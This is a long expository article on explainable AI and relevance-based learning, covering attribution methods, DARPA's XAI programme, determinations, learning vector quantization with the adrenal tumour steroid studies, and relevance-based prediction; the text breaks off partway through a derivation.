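# Explainable AI and relevance-based learning: what they show about how a model reaches its outputs

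## What it means to explain a learned model

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that try to show why a trained model gave a particular output. Most of them start with a finished model, such as a neural network that labels X-rays or scores loan applications, and produce something a person can read: a list of the inputs that mattered, a coloured map laid over an image, a rule, or a similar past case. Other methods, some of them older, build information about what is relevant into the model before or during training. These are loosely called "relevance-based learning".

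### From examples to a function

A learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, by Mahadevan and Tadepalli, describes a learner that must predict which language a person speaks. Each example lists one person's height, weight, nationality, place of work and so on, together with that person's language. The learner must find a function from descriptions to languages that fits the examples and is also correct for other people. Each input variable, such as nationality, is called a feature. In other problems, a feature may be a pixel, a word or a blood test result.

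A programmer usually chooses the general form of the function, and training sets the many numbers in it, called weights. Training compares the model's outputs with the right answers, calculates how fast the error would change as each weight changes, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. These rates of change make up the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Many explanation methods start with a different gradient, that of the output with respect to the input features, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes.

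A neural network arranges the computation in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies some simple bend to it (replacing negative values by zero, for instance) and passes the result on. Units between the inputs and the output are hidden units. Take an invented model that scores the risk of an illness from two blood values, a and b, using two hidden units:

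h₁ = max(0, a + b − 3)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = 2h₁ − 3h₂

Anna has a = 2 and b = 4, so h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and her score is 6. Ben has a = 4 and b = 2, so h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2 and his score is 0. A slight rise in a raises Anna's score by 2 points per unit. For Ben, the same rise increases both hidden units and lowers his score by 1 point per unit. The weights are the same for both patients, so someone who has read all of them still cannot say whether a higher a counts for or against the illness without knowing which patient it is.

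With two hidden units, one can work through the four on-off combinations by hand. With a hundred hidden units and a hundred features, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and large networks have billions of weights. Someone with the file for such a network can read every weight without learning why the network produced a given output. Size also makes models with readable parts hard to interpret. Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023) point out in *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* that a decision tree becomes hard to interpret as it grows, and that a random forest, which combines many trees, is no longer interpretable at all, although every split in it is a plain if-then rule.

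### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Interpretability has no settled definition. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two, neither of them mathematical. The first, from Tim Miller, is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The second, from Been Kim and colleagues, is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. A model can meet the second definition without meeting the first, since someone who has watched a spam filter for a year may predict its results well without knowing how it works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines interpretability more strictly, as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The phrase "from its structure alone" rules out predictions based only on watching the filter, and it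 makes interpretability a property of the model.

An explanation is an answer that a person or a program gives to a question about the model. Molnar uses the word only for explanations of individual predictions. Sarpong and Commey use it more widely, for justifications by example, rule, concept or counterfactual (what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change). Feature attribution, which gives each feature a score, is only one narrow kind. An explanation is a claim about the model, so it can be false, and a false explanation may be just as easy to read as a true one.

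Transparency concerns whether outsiders can see the code, the weights, the training data and the records of how a company built the system. A company that publishes its model's code and weights has made the model transparent without explaining any decision. Lisboa and colleagues take from Jenna Burrell a distinction between three kinds of opacity: intentional, where an owner protects intellectual property; a matter of literacy, where only data scientists can read the system; and intrinsic, where even data scientists can't understand it. Publication removes only the intentional kind. A bank can also explain a decision without transparency, by giving an applicant a true reason for a refusal while keeping its model secret.

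Legal texts blur the distinction between transparency and interpretability. Lisboa and colleagues observe that regulations tend to speak of transparency and trustworthiness where engineers would speak of interpretability and explanation. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that they discuss called for "a certain degree of transparency" in high-risk systems and also required that users be able to interpret the output, which disclosure alone would not ensure. Technical writers, including Lisboa and colleagues, add to the confusion by also calling a model "transparent" when it is simple enough to follow.

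### Where an explanation comes from and how far it reaches

Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure run after training has finished. A model is interpretable by design if its builders intend its own structure to serve as the explanation. The standard examples are a linear formula with five terms and a short decision tree. Lisboa and colleagues call a model "explainable" if experts can follow it afterwards with extra tools, and "interpretable" if experts can follow it easily, in reasonable time, because of how its designers made it. Molnar uses the words interchangeably, so readers have to check how each text uses them. Some models fall between the post-hoc and by-design approaches. Self-explaining neural networks, for example, have to behave like a linear model near any one input while remaining non-linear overall.

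A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Either kind can be post-hoc or by design. Scores for the features behind one refused loan are post-hoc and local. If an analyst fits a small decision tree to the inputs and outputs of a large network and then reads the tree, the explanation is post-hoc and global, though the tree may disagree with the network on some inputs. When a short tree makes the predictions itself, the whole tree is the global explanation, and the path one case takes through it is the local one. A local explanation that is correct for one case may be wrong for another, as with the rate of plus 2 for blood value a, which is correct for Anna but not for Ben.

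### Leave-one-out

The simplest test of whether an input matters is to remove it, run the model again and see how much the output changes. This is leave-one-out. For a model f and an input x,

effect of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i removed).

Most models need a number for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value with a stand-in, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: zero, the population average, a value drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice matters a great deal. Here are the leave-one-out effects for Anna, first with a baseline of 0 for both blood values and then with a baseline of 3, supposing 3 is the average for each.

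| Baseline | Score with a removed | Effect of a | Score with b removed | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | −6 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The contribution of blood value a to Anna's score depends on the baseline, and more than one figure can be correct. Her a raised the score by 4 compared with having none in her blood, but lowered it by 2 compared with the average patient, whose a is higher. A doctor would probably want the average as the baseline, since a patient with neither substance in the blood may not exist, and the model's output for such a patient may mean very little.

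Leave-one-out has two other weaknesses, even when everyone agrees on the baseline. First, with the baseline at 0, the effects of a and b add up to 16, but the score differs from the all-zero score by only 6, so the effects are not shares of the output. Second, if either of two features is enough to produce an output, removing one changes nothing. For example, if an alarm sounds when at least one of two sensors fires, and both fire, leave-one-out gives each sensor an effect of zero, even though the alarm depends only on those sensors. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many orders of adding features, are largely a response to these two problems.

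### How explainable AI became a field

Explanation looked easier when AI systems mostly drew logical inferences from hand-written rules. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, acknowledge that such systems could trace their steps but judge their explanations inadequate for users, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The systems were also too brittle for real problems. The complaint about explanations matters because even a trace of rules, which is a very faithful record, did not give people the understanding they wanted.

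Machine learning then replaced hand-written rules with internal representations that no person had chosen, so there was no longer a trace of rules to follow. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme that did much to establish the name "explainable AI". DARPA defined an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in future. Gunning and Aha say the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people understand through effective explanations, and because the programme drew on the psychology of explanation.

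In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA sorted the technical approaches into three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features or generate explanations. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models from the start. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished model as a black box and inferring an approximate, readable model from its behaviour. DARPA regarded deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the reverse. Gunning and Aha call the graph of this trade-off "notional", meaning that it illustrates an expected relationship rather than measured results.

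To evaluate explanations, the programme planned for teams to have people perform a task under four conditions: with the system's explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system giving none, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. The teams would then measure the users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on the task and whether their trust was appropriate. The programme considered an explanation effective only if it helped somebody, so it did not think an automatic score could replace testing with people.

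### What people want explanations for

DARPA had end users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue a lead that an algorithm has flagged, or an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. Gunning and Aha list six questions such a user can ask the system: why it acted as it did, why it did not choose an alternative, when it works well, when it fails, when the user can rely on its advice, and how to correct a mistake.

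A local explanation might show the user why the system acted as it did, but the user cannot predict from it alone when the system will break down, because that depends on how the model behaves on inputs the user has not seen.

A developer debugging a model wants to know which feature led to a mistake and whether the model depends on something it should ignore. The explanation has to be true of the model, even if the model's reasoning is flawed.

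A scientist who has trained a model on molecular data, for example, mostly wants to learn about the molecules, and so needs to know which of the model's input-output relations also hold in the real system. An accurate post-hoc description of the model does not settle this. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing explanations of the model with explanations of the real system, because most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. In the blood example, leave-one-out shows how the score changes when someone changes the number a in the input, but not what happens to a patient when a drug lowers a.

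Users who must act on a model's advice want to know whether to follow it in a given case. Lisboa and colleagues imagine a stock-market forecasting service whose customers see the factors behind each forecast and judge for themselves whether to rely on it. These customers need a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones, and a full account of the model might not help them do that.

A person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, wants to know what it was based on and whether they can contest it or get a different result. Some lawyers read a "right to explanation" into the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, but Lisboa and colleagues report that others doubt the right exists. They also cite Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who argue that explanations for legal purposes should focus on the relative impact of individual attributes on the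 decision. Lisboa and colleagues conclude from this that post-hoc methods suit the law rather well. These methods plausibly provide the right form of explanation, but the impacts reported to the applicant may not be the real ones.

Auditors, finally, want to know whether a system is safe or fair enough to use, including in untested situations. Doshi-Velez and Kim list properties that explanations might help to confirm, in a list that Lisboa and colleagues reproduce. They include the absence of discrimination against protected groups, the privacy of sensitive data and the stability of predictions under small changes. Claims about these properties cover many inputs, often rare ones. Unlike a developer debugging the same model in private, an auditor may also have to deal with a developer who wants a particular answer.

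### Relevance in several senses

The phrase "relevance-based learning" covers more than one school of thought. In its strict use, it comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and is taught in courses based on the book. Athabasca University's *Explanation-based and relevance-based learning*, for example, refers students to two sections of the third edition. FAU's *Relevance-Based Learning*, a 2021 lecture at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, introduces the idea with a traveller who meets Fernando, a Brazilian who speaks Portuguese. The traveller may reasonably conclude that Brazilians speak Portuguese, but not that they are all called Fernando, because the traveller already knows that nationality determines language, with some exceptions, and does not determine first names.

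A statement that the values of some attributes fix the value of another is called a determination. Davies and Russell proposed determinations in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* as a way to specify, before anyone knows the answer to a question, what information is relevant enough to decide it. The traveller could know that nationality determines language without knowing anything about Brazil. Mahadevan and Tadepalli define relevance more loosely, calling one feature relevant to another if its presence in an object affects whether the other is present too.

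Two closely related methods have similar names. Relevance learning is used in prototype classifiers, which label a new case by comparing it with stored typical cases. It learns how much each feature should count in that comparison. Relevance-based prediction is a forecasting method that assigns relevance to past cases rather than features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has little in common with either beyond the word "relevance". It passes an output score from a trained network back through the layers to the inputs, so Sarpong and Commey class it with the attribution methods.

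| Name | What has relevance | Where the relevance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with determinations | attributes, for deciding another attribute | background knowledge, usually stated before training |
| Relevance learning | features, in a measure of distance | training, together with the classifier |
| Relevance-based prediction | past cases, for a new case | a formula applied when making the forecast |
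| Layer-wise relevance propagation | features, for one output | a calculation on a finished network |

What "relevance 0.4" means for a blood value depends on the method that produced it. In a prototype classifier with relevance learning, 0.4 is a weight the model uses every time it measures a distance, so changing it would change the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation calculates the 0.4 after the model has produced its output, as a description of how the model computed that output, and the description may be wrong.

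## Learning which inputs are relevant

The traveller uses the determination that nationality fixes language to conclude that Fernando's compatriots speak Portuguese too. Davies and Russell asked what a determination must contain for such a conclusion to follow. Similarity between Fernando and his compatriots isn't enough to support it. Someone who has examined one red robin will expect the next robin's legs to be longer than its beak, as the first robin's were, but won't expect the same scratch on its beak, although the two birds are equally alike in both cases. The rule that all Brazilians speak Portuguese would support the conclusion, but a traveller who already knew that rule would learn nothing from meeting Fernando about which language Brazilians speak.

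### Determinations

A determination is weaker than the rule and stronger than similarity. Nationality determines language if, for any two people x and y,

Nationality(x) = Nationality(y) ⇒ Language(x) = Language(y).

In words, people who share a nationality share a language, whichever language that is. If this is true and one Brazilian speaks Portuguese, it follows by logic alone that every Brazilian does. Davies and Russell also give a more general definition, under which if anyone of a given nationality speaks a language, everyone of that nationality speaks it. This version allows people to speak two languages, as long as all their compatriots speak both.

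Davies and Russell describe a program that has to find the native language of Jack, who is British, male and six feet tall. The database also contains Giuseppe, who is Italian, male, six feet tall and speaks Italian, and Jill, who is British, female, slightly shorter and speaks English. A program that looked for the most similar person would choose Giuseppe. Their program looks up what determines native language, finds that nationality does, searches for someone else who is British, and gives Jill's language as the answer. It never examines height or sex. The explanation of the answer is short and complete, and it accurately describes how the program worked even if nationality doesn't determine native language.

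The definition allows no exceptions. Two Swiss people with different native languages would make the rule false, so Davies and Russell exclude the Swiss by name.

### Why determinations reduce the data needed

Suppose each example has n yes/no attributes and the learner must predict a yes/no answer. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of attribute values. Without further assumptions, the answer for one combination implies nothing about the others, so the learner has to see them all. If the learner knows which d attributes determine the answer, it has only 2ᵈ cases to learn, because examples that agree on those attributes must have the same answer. With n = 10 and d = 3, that means 8 cases instead of 1,024.

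Examples usually arrive at random and with repeats. If all cases are equally likely, a learner needs about 22 examples on average to see all 8 cases, and about 7,700 to see all 1,024. The comparison is a little unfair because practical learners all start with assumptions. A decision-tree learner, for instance, prefers short trees.

The learner may know that only three of ten attributes matter without knowing which three. There are 120 ways to choose the three attributes and 256 possible yes/no functions for each choice, so at most 30,720 functions remain. In the worst case, each example's answer rules out at most half of the remaining functions, so the learner needs at least 15 examples, compared with 8 if it knows which three attributes matter and 1,024 if it knows nothing. Most of the saving comes from knowing that few attributes matter.

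### Finding the smallest determination in a table

Davies and Russell leave open how a program could acquire determinations for itself, and call learning them from examples "conceptually straightforward, if pragmatically troublesome". Conceptually, the program searches for the smallest set of attributes consistent with the data. It tries the empty set, then each attribute alone, then every pair, and so on. It rejects a set as soon as it finds two rows that agree on every attribute in the set but have different answers.

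Here is an invented table of parcels, in which the program must learn when a parcel needs a customs form.

| Parcel | Abroad | Goods | Heavy | Express | Form needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The empty set fails because the answers vary. Parcels 1 and 3 have different answers but differ only in whether they contain goods, so any consistent set must include "goods". Likewise, parcels 1 and 6 differ only in whether they go abroad, so the set must also include "abroad". No single attribute is therefore enough, and the only pair that could work is "abroad" and "goods". Checking all six rows confirms that this pair is consistent.

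The program then fits a decision tree using only those two attributes. Russell and Norvig's textbook calls this combination of search and tree fitting relevance-based decision-tree learning. The tree splits first on "abroad", which settles three of the six parcels, since no inland parcel needs a form. It then splits the parcels going abroad on "goods". An ordinary tree learner would find the same tree here. The search is more useful when there are many attributes and few rows, since an irrelevant attribute may then fit the answers by chance and get into the tree.

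The search may take a lot of computation. With ten attributes, three of them relevant, the program examines at most 176 sets. With a hundred attributes, ten of them relevant, there are about 17 trillion sets of size ten alone.

Errors in the data cause a worse problem. Suppose a clerk wrongly records "no form" for a seventh parcel, which goes abroad, contains goods, and is neither heavy nor express. This parcel differs from parcel 1 only in weight and from parcel 2 only in express service, yet its recorded answer differs from theirs. Any consistent set must now include all four attributes, so one wrong label doubles the number of attributes the search identifies as relevant. If the mislabelled parcel had matched parcel 2 on every attribute, no set would have been consistent.

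The obvious fix is to tolerate a few exceptions. Davies proposed a statistical counterpart of determination, which he called uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). If the program accepts one exception in the parcel table, "abroad" and "goods" pass again, but so do "abroad" and "express". Seven rows are too few to distinguish a real determination with an error in it from an accidental determination.

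More data of the same kind may not settle a tie between two sets of columns. Suppose the depot puts a blue label on every parcel going abroad and no others, and the table has a column for labels. Then "abroad" with "goods" and "blue label" with "goods" are equally small and consistent, however many parcels the depot records. A program that stops at the first consistent set it finds will use whichever of the two columns, "abroad" or "blue label", comes first in the table. The trees built from the two sets give the same outputs until somebody puts a blue label on an inland parcel by mistake. A program could instead report every smallest set, which would at least show the user that the data fit them equally well.

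### Learning weights for a distance

A determination either includes an attribute or leaves it out, and it requires values to match exactly. This works for nationality but not for blood values, which are almost never identical in two patients. Prototype classifiers can handle such measurements. In learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1986, each class has one or more prototypes, and a new case gets the label of the nearest prototype. A doctor can read a prototype like a patient's record because it is a list of ordinary feature values. *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization* (2024) counts the LVQ family among the methods of explainable AI.

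The result depends on what "nearest" means. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider (2006), in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, let training decide this, using the distance

d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ.

Here x is the new case, w is a prototype, and Λ is a matrix of weights with one row and one column for each feature. Because Λ equals ΩᵀΩ, the distance is the squared length of Ω(x − w) and cannot be negative. In effect, Ω maps the data into new coordinates, where the model measures ordinary squared distance.

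The simpler, older version is generalized relevance learning vector quantization (GRLVQ), which allows non-zero weights only on the diagonal of Λ. The distance is then a weighted sum of squared differences, with one weight λᵢ per feature and all weights adding up to 1. Anna can again serve as the example, with blood values a = 2 and b = 4. An invented classifier has a healthy prototype at a = 1, b = 1 and an ill prototype at a = 4, b = 3. Anna's squared differences from the healthy prototype are 1 for a and 9 for b, and from the ill prototype they are 4 and 1. With equal weights of 0.5, her distance is 5 from the healthy prototype and 2.5 from the ill one, so the model labels her ill. With weights of 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, the distances are 1.8 and 3.7, so the model labels her healthy.

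Training finds the weights and moves the prototypes at the same time. For each training case, let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype with the right label and d⁻ the distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The cost to minimise is the sum over all cases of

Φ((d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)),

where Φ is an increasing function, often just the identity. The fraction lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the model labels the case correctly. Gradient descent on this cost pulls the nearest right prototype towards the case and pushes the nearest wrong one away. The update for the weights, as *A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) gives it, lowers a feature's weight if the case differs from the right prototype on that feature, and raises it if the case differs from the wrong one.

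If Anna is in fact healthy, her cost at equal weights is (5 − 2.5)/7.5, or 0.33. With the prototypes fixed, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.56 for a and 0.44 for b and lowers her cost to 0.25. The model still labels her ill, but further steps in the same direction would correct the label.

With the weights at 0.9 and 0.1, the model labels Anna healthy because she is 1.9 further from the ill prototype than from the healthy one. Blood value a contributes 2.7 in favour of "healthy" and b contributes 0.8 against. These contributions add up exactly to the 1.9 difference that decides the label, and calculating them requires no separate explanation method.

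### Relevance of features in combination

GRLVQ has a weakness that *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) points out: it does not take account of features that are relevant only in combination. Generalized matrix learning vector quantization (GMLVQ), the version that Biehl and colleagues introduced, fills in the rest of Λ to allow for these. Suppose the illness depends on the difference between a and b. GMLVQ can learn

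Λ = ½ × [1 −1; −1 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The distance is then half the square of the difference in a − b. For Anna, a − b is −2. For the healthy prototype it is 0 and for the ill one 1, so her distances are 2 and 4.5.

| Weights | Distance to healthy | Distance to ill | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | ill |
| Diagonal, 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | healthy |
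| Matrix using a − b | 2 | 4.5 | healthy |

Users of GMLVQ normally read the diagonal of Λ as the relevance of each feature. Training scales Λ so that its diagonal adds up to 1, so a feature with an entry of 0.4 has 40% of the total. The matrix in the last row of the table has 0.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, the same as the equal weights in the first row, but the two give Anna opposite labels because the last matrix also has off-diagonal entries of −0.5. A bar chart of relevances leaves these entries out. They also make it harder to divide a single decision among the features, since part of each distance comes from a and b jointly.

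A feature's weight also depends on its units. If a laboratory reports feature a in milligrams rather than grams, the differences in a become a thousand times larger, and a much smaller weight gives the same distances. Analysts therefore usually rescale every feature to the same spread before training, and the relevances refer to the rescaled features.

### Adrenal tumours

The best-known medical use of GMLVQ concerns tumours of the adrenal glands, which produce steroid hormones. Doctors often find these tumours by chance on scans. Most are harmless adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which have a poor prognosis, and scans don't separate the two well. In 2011 Arlt, Biehl and colleagues, in *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*, measured 32 steroids in 24-hour urine samples from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. They expressed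 the values relative to those of 88 healthy people, then trained GMLVQ 1,000 times, each time on a random 90% of the patients, and tested it on the other 10%.

Averaged over the runs, the diagonal of Λ gave the highest relevance to three steroids, abbreviated THS, 5-PT and 5-PD. With all 32 steroids, the model could detect 90% of the carcinomas (its sensitivity) while correctly ruling out cancer in 90% of the adenomas (its specificity). With only the nine most relevant steroids, both figures were 88%. The smaller set had nine steroids because a faster laboratory method could measure only about ten at a time.

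Arlt and colleagues also tried two standard statistical methods. Given all 32 steroids, linear discriminant analysis overfitted badly and logistic regression failed to converge. Both worked almost as well as GMLVQ when given only the steroids it had selected. This is decent evidence that the selected steroids separate the two groups, and that their relevance is not just an artifact of GMLVQ. Data from other patients provide some further support. The review *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* reports that in 2015 Kerkhofs and colleagues found THS the most informative of 22 steroids in a group that included 27 carcinomas.

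The 2011 study looked back at patients whose diagnosis was already known. *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* objects that it included metastatic carcinomas, which pose no real diagnostic problem. The objection has some merit, since only 9 of the 45 carcinoma patients had no metastases when they gave their samples. Arlt and a co-author were also inventors on a patent application for the test, to which Biehl had contributed.

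For the EURINE-ACT study, reported in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) recruited patients with newly found adrenal masses between 2011 and 2016. They analysed 2,017 patients from 14 specialist centres in 11 countries, after excluding 101 from seven other centres that had favoured large and suspicious tumours. Their classifier used 15 steroids, and they had trained it on 139 earlier patients. Clinicians did not see its results, so it could not influence the diagnoses used to evaluate it.

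Of the 2,017 patients, 98 (4.9%) had adrenocortical carcinoma. The classifier put 83 of them in its high-risk group, 13 in the moderate group and 2 in the low-risk group. It also put 157 of the other 1,919 patients in the high-risk group, so a high-risk result was right 34.6% of the time. Most of the gap between this and the 2011 figures comes from how rare carcinoma was, since 31% of patients in the 2011 study had it. If 4.9% of patients had the disease, even a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in only about 32% of its positive results. The two standard indicators, tumour size and imaging characteristics, were each right in 19.7% of their positive results. When all three tests were positive, the figure rose to 76.4%, and that group contained 81 of the 98 carcinomas.

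The study also included 65 patients with other cancers in the adrenal gland, and the classifier put only seven of them in the high-risk group. It had prototypes only for carcinoma and adenoma, so it could only score these patients by their distances to those two.

EURINE-ACT tested the labels. It was not designed to test whether the relevance given to each steroid was right. The relevances are the main subject of *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025), a recent application that also considers a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a single boundary. In the linear case, the support vector machine puts the whole classification into one direction, perpendicular to the boundary, and a feature's relevance is its squared coordinate in that direction. GMLVQ can use several directions. The relevance of feature j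 is then

rⱼ = Σₖ σₖ vₖⱼ²,

where the vₖ are the eigenvectors of Λ (the perpendicular directions along which it stretches the data) and the σₖ are its eigenvalues (how much it stretches along each). Two features may have equal relevance although they contribute to quite different directions, so the directions are worth reading along with the totals.

### Correlated features and the choice of profile

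Suppose blood values a and b are always equal, in every patient and every prototype. In GRLVQ, the distance is (λₐ + λ_b) times the squared difference in a, so only the sum of the two weights matters. Putting all the weight on a, all of it on b, or half on each gives the same distances, labels and training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer one of these relevance profiles over another.

GMLVQ has even more freedom. If Ω is the single row (1, 0), it uses only a. The row (6, −5) gives the same result whenever a and b are equal, since 6 − 5 = 1. Its Λ has 36 and 25 on the diagonal, or 0.59 and 0.41 after scaling, so b's relevance rises from 0 to 0.41 without any change in the labels. In general, if the data and prototypes never differ along a direction v, adding any multiple of v to any row of Ω leaves every distance unchanged. Such a direction always exists when there are more features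 than training cases, even if no feature copies another.

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but steroids from the same chemical pathway may well rise together. The training loss then differs slightly between relevance profiles, and chance in the sample can decide which profile has the lowest loss. Models that agreed on all the training data may also give different labels to new patients in whom the two features don't rise together. Averaging over 1,000 random splits, as Arlt and colleagues did, shows how much the profile varies from sample to sample, but not which other profiles would have classified equally well.

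One remedy is to choose the matrix Ω with the smallest entries among all those that give the same distances on the training data. This removes the directions in which the data never differ and leaves a single relevance profile. Two identical features, for example, each get a relevance of 0.5. This equal split is a sensible convention, but the data do not determine it.

In *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010) reported that training often drops too many features, sometimes leaving only one, and proposed a penalty to counter this. The penalty grows without limit as any weight or eigenvalue approaches zero, so it favours an even spread, and it too would divide the weight equally between identical features in GRLVQ. When GRLVQ was trained without the penalty to predict diabetes from eight features in the records of 768 women, it quickly put all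 its weight on plasma glucose. A light penalty reduced its error on held-out patients, to 25.2% at best, but a somewhat heavier one made it worse than no penalty. The improvement suggests that some of the other features were useful, so a feature may still carry information even if the model gives it a relevance of zero and does not use it.

*Regularization in Relevance Learning Vector Quantization Using l one Norms* (2013) takes the opposite approach, using a penalty that favours profiles with few non-zero weights. These are easier to read, but if two features, *a* and *b*, are identical, the penalty favours dropping one of them, no matter which. *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces* (2024) looks for the alternatives instead. It trains GMLVQ, removes the most important direction from the data and trains again. If the first model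 relied on *a* alone, the second will find *b* and classify just as well, so the user can tell that *b*'s low relevance was an accident. But if the first model had used *a* and *b* equally, removing their common direction would remove both, and the second round would find nothing.

In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal developed automatic relevance determination, a form of relevance learning for Bayesian neural networks. The weights leading out of each input have a prior distribution centred on zero, with a separate variance for each input. The data determine these variances along with the weights. MacKay chose the variances that made the observed data most probable, while Neal sampled many plausible values. If an input doesn't help prediction, its variance shrinks and pulls its weights towards zero, so the variance measures the input's relevance. Two identical inputs cause the same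 ambiguity as before. The predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, so the data constrain only the sum of their variances.

### Relevance to the model and relevance in the world

The relevances show which features a model uses, but explaining why a feature matters takes other evidence. Arlt and colleagues drew on steroid chemistry to suggest that THS is high in carcinomas because the enzyme that normally turns a precursor into cortisol is missing or blocked in the tumours, so the precursor builds up and leaves the body as THS. The entry for THS in Λ could be just as large if THS merely accompanied the real cause, or if it were a suppressor variable, which would carry no information about cancer but help to cancel noise in another steroid.

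The model also assigns relevance only to features its designers supply. In EURINE-ACT, 96 of the 98 carcinomas measured at least 4 cm across, but tumour size has no entry in the classifier's relevance matrix because it was not an input.

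## Predicting from relevant past cases

Relevance-based prediction forecasts a number by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, whereas the classifiers for adrenal tumours weight features. In *Relevance-Based Prediction*, Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023) offer the method as a transparent alternative to machine learning. They have a commercial interest in it. Czasonis and Turkington work at State Street Associates, part of the financial company State Street. Kritzman is a founding partner of State Street Associates and runs an investment firm, Windham Capital Management. State Street publishes their articles on *Prediction*, its page of research for clients.

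### Similarity, informativeness and relevance

The method measures distance much as a prototype classifier does, but it calculates the matrix of weights from the spread of the features instead of learning it from the answers. The matrix is the inverse of S, the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A one-point difference therefore counts for more in a feature that varies little. The result is the square of what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance, which was first used to compare human skulls in India. According to Vereckey, in *This new forecasting model is better than machine learning, researchers say*, Kritzman and his colleagues arrived at it independently in the late 1990s while looking for a measure of unusual market returns.

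Let xₜ be the present circumstances, xᵢ those of a past case, and m the average of all past cases. Then

similarity = −½ (xᵢ − xₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − xₜ)

informativeness of xᵢ = (xᵢ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − m)

relevance rᵢ = similarity + ½ (informativeness of xᵢ + informativeness of xₜ).

A past case is relevant if it resembles the present and differs from the average. Czasonis and colleagues justify the second condition with information theory, which measures the information in an event by the negative logarithm of its probability. For normally distributed data, this information grows in proportion to the Mahalanobis distance from the average. The argument is weaker for financial data, which often have far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

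With N past cases, each case gets the weight 1/N + rᵢ/(N − 1). In an invented example, a forecaster predicts next year's unemployment using today's interest rate of 6% and data from four past years. The average rate is 4%, the variance is 6.67, and the informativeness of the present is 0.6.

| Year | Interest rate | Unemployment a year later | Similarity | Informativeness | Relevance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
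| A | 1% | 4% | −1.875 | 1.35 | −0.9 | −0.05 |
| B | 3% | 4% | −0.675 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | 5% | 5% | −0.075 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| D | 7% | 9% | −0.075 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The forecast is −0.05 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.55 × 9 = 7.1%. Years C and D are equally close to the present, but D gets more weight because its rate was more unusual. Year A has a negative weight, so higher unemployment after A would have lowered the forecast.

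### Why all the cases together give linear regression

An ordinary regression line through the four points has a slope of 0.8 and also predicts 7.1%. This always happens. Write u for xᵢ − m and v for xₜ − m, so that xᵢ − xₜ is u − v. Relevance is then

−½ (u − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u − v) + ½ uᵀ S⁻¹ u + ½ vᵀ S⁻¹ v.

Multiplying out the first term produces −½ uᵀ S⁻¹ u and −½ vᵀ S⁻¹ v, which cancel the other two terms, and leaves only

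rᵢ = vᵀ S⁻¹ u = (xₜ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − m).

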